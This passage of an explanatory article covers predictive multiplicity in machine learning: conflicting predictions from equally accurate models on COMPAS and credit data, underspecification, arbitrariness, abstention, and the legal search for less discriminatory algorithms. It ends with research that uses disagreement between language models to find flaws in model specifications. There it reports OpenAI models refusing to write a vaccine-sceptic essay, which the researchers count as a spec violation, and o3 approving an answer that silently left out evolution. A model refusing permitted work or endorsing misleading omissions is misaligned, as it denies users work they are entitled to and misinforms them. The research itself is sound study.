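| B | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | 8, 9 | 4, 9 | 60%, 60% |
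| C | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 7, 8 | 4, 7 | 60%, 20% |
| D | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 3, 8 | 3, 4 | 40%, 40% |

Each model is right about eight of the ten applicants. Replacing A with any other model changes two decisions, so discrepancy is 20%. Applicants 3, 4, 7 and 9 would each get a different decision from at least one of the other models than A gives, so ambiguity is 40%. All four models wrongly reject applicant 8, so neither measure counts that applicant.

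Marx and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for simple linear models. For each person, they searched for the most accurate model that reversed that person's prediction, and counted the person as ambiguous if that model's error was within the tolerance. Across eight datasets about people in the US criminal justice system, between 4% and 53% of people could get conflicting predictions from models within one percentage point of the best. For COMPAS, a common dataset for studying rearrest prediction, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%.

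Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus $\epsilon$. The best linear model for COMPAS was wrong about a third of the time, so equally accurate models could disagree on many predictions. For the credit models the limit is 40%, but their discrepancy is only half that because they share a mistake.

Ambiguity can also differ between groups. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which examined risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, found ambiguity in rearrest prediction of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. It also found that the results depend on the accuracy measure used to define a competing model, so auditors shouldn't apply one system's figure to another.

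Comparing a pool of trained models gives lower estimates of multiplicity than an exact search. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 COMPAS models with different amounts of regularisation and found only 10% ambiguity and 7% discrepancy. A pool can therefore reveal multiplicity but can't rule it out. But the exact figure of 44% includes conflicts with models that nobody was likely to train, so the pool may be a better guide to what could realistically have happened to a defendant.

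### Same test score, different behaviour

Models that behave differently in use may score equally well on an ordinary accuracy test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. They looked for differences between such models with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one kind of behaviour.

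In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The networks that did best on ordinary pictures were not reliably the best on altered ones.

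Most of the damage was common to all the networks, though. Pixelation cut their average accuracy by 56 points, to 19.7%, and the differences between networks were small by comparison. Someone who looked only at those differences would miss the larger drop that all the networks shared.

Two medical tests gave similar but weaker evidence. Ten retinal-image models varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test. Ten models for skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation, except on one of the darker types. D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

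D'Amour and colleagues' test of gender stereotypes shows both kinds of problem. They trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and adapted each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the standard test. The researchers checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Chance in training made some models rely on gender much more than others, but all of them relied on it to some extent, so choosing the least biased model would have reduced the bias without removing it.

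### How many decisions turn on chance

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often the outcome depends on which examples happened to be in the training sample. They trained 101 models on bootstrap samples of the same data, had each one classify the same held-out people, and repeated this for ten ways of splitting the data. If $B_0$ of the $B$ models choose one answer for a person and $B_1$ choose the other, the person's *self-consistency* is

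$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

This is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree. It is 1 when they are unanimous and about 0.5 when they split evenly.

With random forests, a method that pools many decision trees, about half the people in the COMPAS data scored below 0.7, which means that for each of them at least 19 of the 101 models predicted a different outcome from the majority. For nearly a quarter of people, the models split so evenly that any single model's prediction was effectively random.

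Self-consistency in COMPAS was almost the same across racial groups. In Old Adult, a dataset for predicting income, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women. The COMPAS result doesn't contradict the large racial gap Marx and colleagues found, because they predicted a different outcome and counted any linear model that was nearly as accurate as the best.

Cooper and colleagues also found that, once they accounted for this arbitrariness, error rates differed little between groups on almost every benchmark they tried. They conclude that researchers who studied only one or a few models have often mistaken random variation for unfairness. That is a good reason to train many models before reporting a gap between groups. But error rates are measured against the labels in the data, so similar error rates don't show that the labels are fair.

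### When every model learns the same bias

Disagreement among retrained models reveals decisions that depend on chance, but not a bias that all the models learned from the labels or data. Cooper and colleagues note that models can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong.

For example, a bank might train its models on the past decisions of loan officers who refused everyone from the east of the city. Suppose 80% of applicants from either side would repay. All 101 retrained models could learn to refuse everyone from the east, and their self-consistency on those applicants would be 1. An accuracy test on other past decisions would count these refusals as correct, although 80% of them would be mistakes. Reweighting can't help either, because the records contain no approved applicant from the east to emphasise.

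*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same asymmetry between agreement and disagreement in language models that work on software. The testers found the first silent error in one set of translations because a second model, which they tried for its lower cost, disagreed with the original.

Comparing approval rates shows that nobody from the east gets a loan, but not whether there was a good reason. Comparing error rates by group can show that if the labels are sound, but here they are not. The bank can't even calculate how often its models reject good applicants from the east, because the officers' records list none. It needs labels from outside the process that created the bias, such as another lender's repayment records or the results of lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse.

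An auditor can test a model without labels by using paired inputs, which are two copies of an application that differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and checking whether the decision changes. The sentences about doctors worked this way. However, if the bank's models rely on addresses, changing an applicant's recorded race will not change the decision, even if the two halves of the city are divided by race. A paired test can therefore show that a model uses an attribute directly, but passing it doesn't rule out discrimination through a substitute such as an address.

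### Abstaining where models disagree

An operator can also use disagreement between models to decide which cases to leave to a person. A lender that required all four credit models to agree would decide six applications automatically and send those of applicants 3, 4, 7 and 9 to a person. Five of the six automatic decisions would be correct, but the lender would still wrongly reject applicant 8.

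Cooper and colleagues tested a rule that abstains when self-consistency is below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. In a second version, each of the 101 models is itself a bagged ensemble. These ensembles agree more often, so the system abstains less. The table gives the rate of false negatives (people wrongly placed in the negative class) among those the system classified.

| Data and group | Single model, on average | Abstention | Abstention with bagged members |
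|---|---|---|---|
| Old Adult, women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Old Adult, men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic or Latino | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| New York mortgages, everyone else | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

Both versions lowered the rate for every group, but the gaps between groups didn't always shrink. On Old Adult, simple abstention narrowed the gap from 6.3 to 4.1 points, although the men's rate remained more than twice the women's. On the mortgage data, the gap widened from 0.7 points to 1.1, and to 2.2 with bagged members, because Hispanic and Latino applicants benefited less.

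The abstentions were well chosen. On Old Adult, the first version's error rate was 8% for the people it classified and would have been nearly 40% for those it left out. But it left out many people, especially men. With random forests on COMPAS, almost half of all cases would fall below the threshold.

The error rates in the table exclude those people, and what happens to them can create a new gap between groups. Suppose the models approve 60% of the cases they decide in each of two groups, while human reviewers approve 40% of the rest. If the system abstains on 30% of one group and 10% of the other, the overall approval rates are 54% and 58%. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw abstention rates differ much between groups, but an operator should measure both those rates and the reviewers' decisions.

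### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When several models are equally accurate, a firm can choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. For example, if credit model A approves 80% of western applicants and 40% of eastern ones, and an equally accurate model B approves 60% of each, the firm can choose model B.

If the districts are divided by race, that choice may matter under US law. Under *disparate impact* doctrine, a claimant must first show that a practice disadvantages a protected group, and the firm must then show a business justification. A firm that does so can still be liable if the claimant offers an alternative that meets the same needs with less disparity.

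*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that a firm should have to look for a less discriminatory alternative itself before it deploys a model. Because of multiplicity, such an alternative almost always exists. A practice is hardly "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found a fairer model that works as well. Developers already compare many versions for accuracy and can compare disparities at the same time, while claimants usually lack the data, money and expertise to search. The paper also cites Upstart's lending models, for which an independent monitor found versions with less disparity and comparable performance.

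In the early 1970s, some courts expected employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975, the Supreme Court instead said it was for the claimant to show that one did, and Congress adopted that framework in 1991. By 2024, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), several federal and state regulators had told firms to search for alternatives.

Critics object that such a search has no natural end, since the next model might always be a little fairer, and that nobody has said how much a firm must spend. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) agrees that the law is inconsistent on this. In 2020, for instance, the US housing department said firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative.

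They propose a rule that lets a firm stop training models once the expected reduction in disparity from another model falls below $c/b$, where $c$ is the cost of training that model and $b$ is the value the firm places on each unit of reduced disparity. With a cost of \$2,000 and a value of \$100,000 per percentage point, that threshold is 0.02 points. Their algorithm uses the models trained so far to calculate a high-probability upper bound on the expected reduction, which the firm can show to a court. On credit and housing data, each new model reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than ten were enough.

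This largely answers the objection about endless searching, at least when searching means rerunning the same random training process. The certificate doesn't cover choices that the process never tries, such as different features or better data, which might bring a larger improvement. The firm also sets $b$, so a firm that places little value on reducing disparity could stop early and still have a valid certificate.

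Black and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model with a large disparity leaves little error to redistribute, which limits the possible improvement. A fairness criterion may also leave many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues looked for COMPAS models that were close to the best on both accuracy and racial disparity, they found 102. Narrowing the gap can also leave the models' shared errors in place. Model B equalises approval rates partly by accepting applicant 9, who will default, and it still denies applicant 8 a loan.

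### Testing the written guidelines for language models

Some AI companies publish documents that set out how their language models should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. If two passages conflict, or the text doesn't cover a situation, models trained on it may respond in different ways. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement to look for such passages, an approach they relate to Query by Committee:

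1. Draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. Have three language models write requests that force a choice between the two values, with variants that lean towards one or the other. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests.
3. Collect answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
4. Have a language model write a scale for each request, then score every answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).
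5. Take the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value. The larger of the two is the disagreement score, and 1.5 or more counts as high.

More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. To check whether the disagreement pointed to faults in the guidelines, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 requests from each of three sets and compared the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three language models judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or unclear.

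| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Disagreement strongly predicted that at least one answer would fail. This is partly to be expected, since five very different answers are less likely to all satisfy the same rules. The last row is better evidence about the guidelines. If the rules are clear and consistent, at least one of five varied answers should usually be acceptable, so a failure by all five suggests a conflict in the text. All five failed 4.6 times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed, but still on only about one in 20 requests. Within the OpenAI set, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

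These rates depend heavily on the judges, who agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. If an objection from any one judge had been enough, the rate at the highest levels of disagreement would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%. One judge, o3, was also one of the five models tested. Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disputes as further evidence of vague wording. When a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted an answer that omitted both, on the grounds that nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated the omission a breach of factual accuracy.

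A search for disagreement misses apparent faults that the models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the Model Spec, which instructs models to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Their reading is open to dispute because the Model Spec also calls for factual accuracy.

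Newer models may give different results. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) tested models against their own developers' guidelines and found that violation rates fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between models is too indirect a signal of contradictions in a specification. Models can disagree about a consistent text because their training or abilities differ, and they can all resolve a real contradiction in the same way. To check the document itself, the researchers divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had Claude Opus 5 look for pairs of rules that no answer could satisfy together.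 For each pair, the model had to describe a specific situation where the rules conflicted and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

The search cost \$55.62 and reported 13 conflicts, of which two human reviewers confirmed five. In one of them, a developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids adding a comment, and another requires the model to point out the false premise. Xie and colleagues did not run Zhang and colleagues' method on the same document, so it isn't clear which method finds more real faults. Researchers could combine the two, using disagreement to decide where to look and then reading the text to confirm the conflict.

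Disagreements between models can also help people rewrite a rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a test in which models from several companies classified conversations using written definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. When the models disagreed, an AI system traced the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafted a correction for a person to review. In the largest improvement, replacing a one-paragraph definition of harassment with the document produced by this process cut disagreements between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 about users' intent from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations.

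The three strongest models still had 191 disagreements across all categories. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most were truly ambiguous, often because the answer depended on how suspicious one should be of the user. But if a clearly written definition were itself unfair to some group, even models from different companies would agree, and a person would have to question the definition to discover the unfairness.
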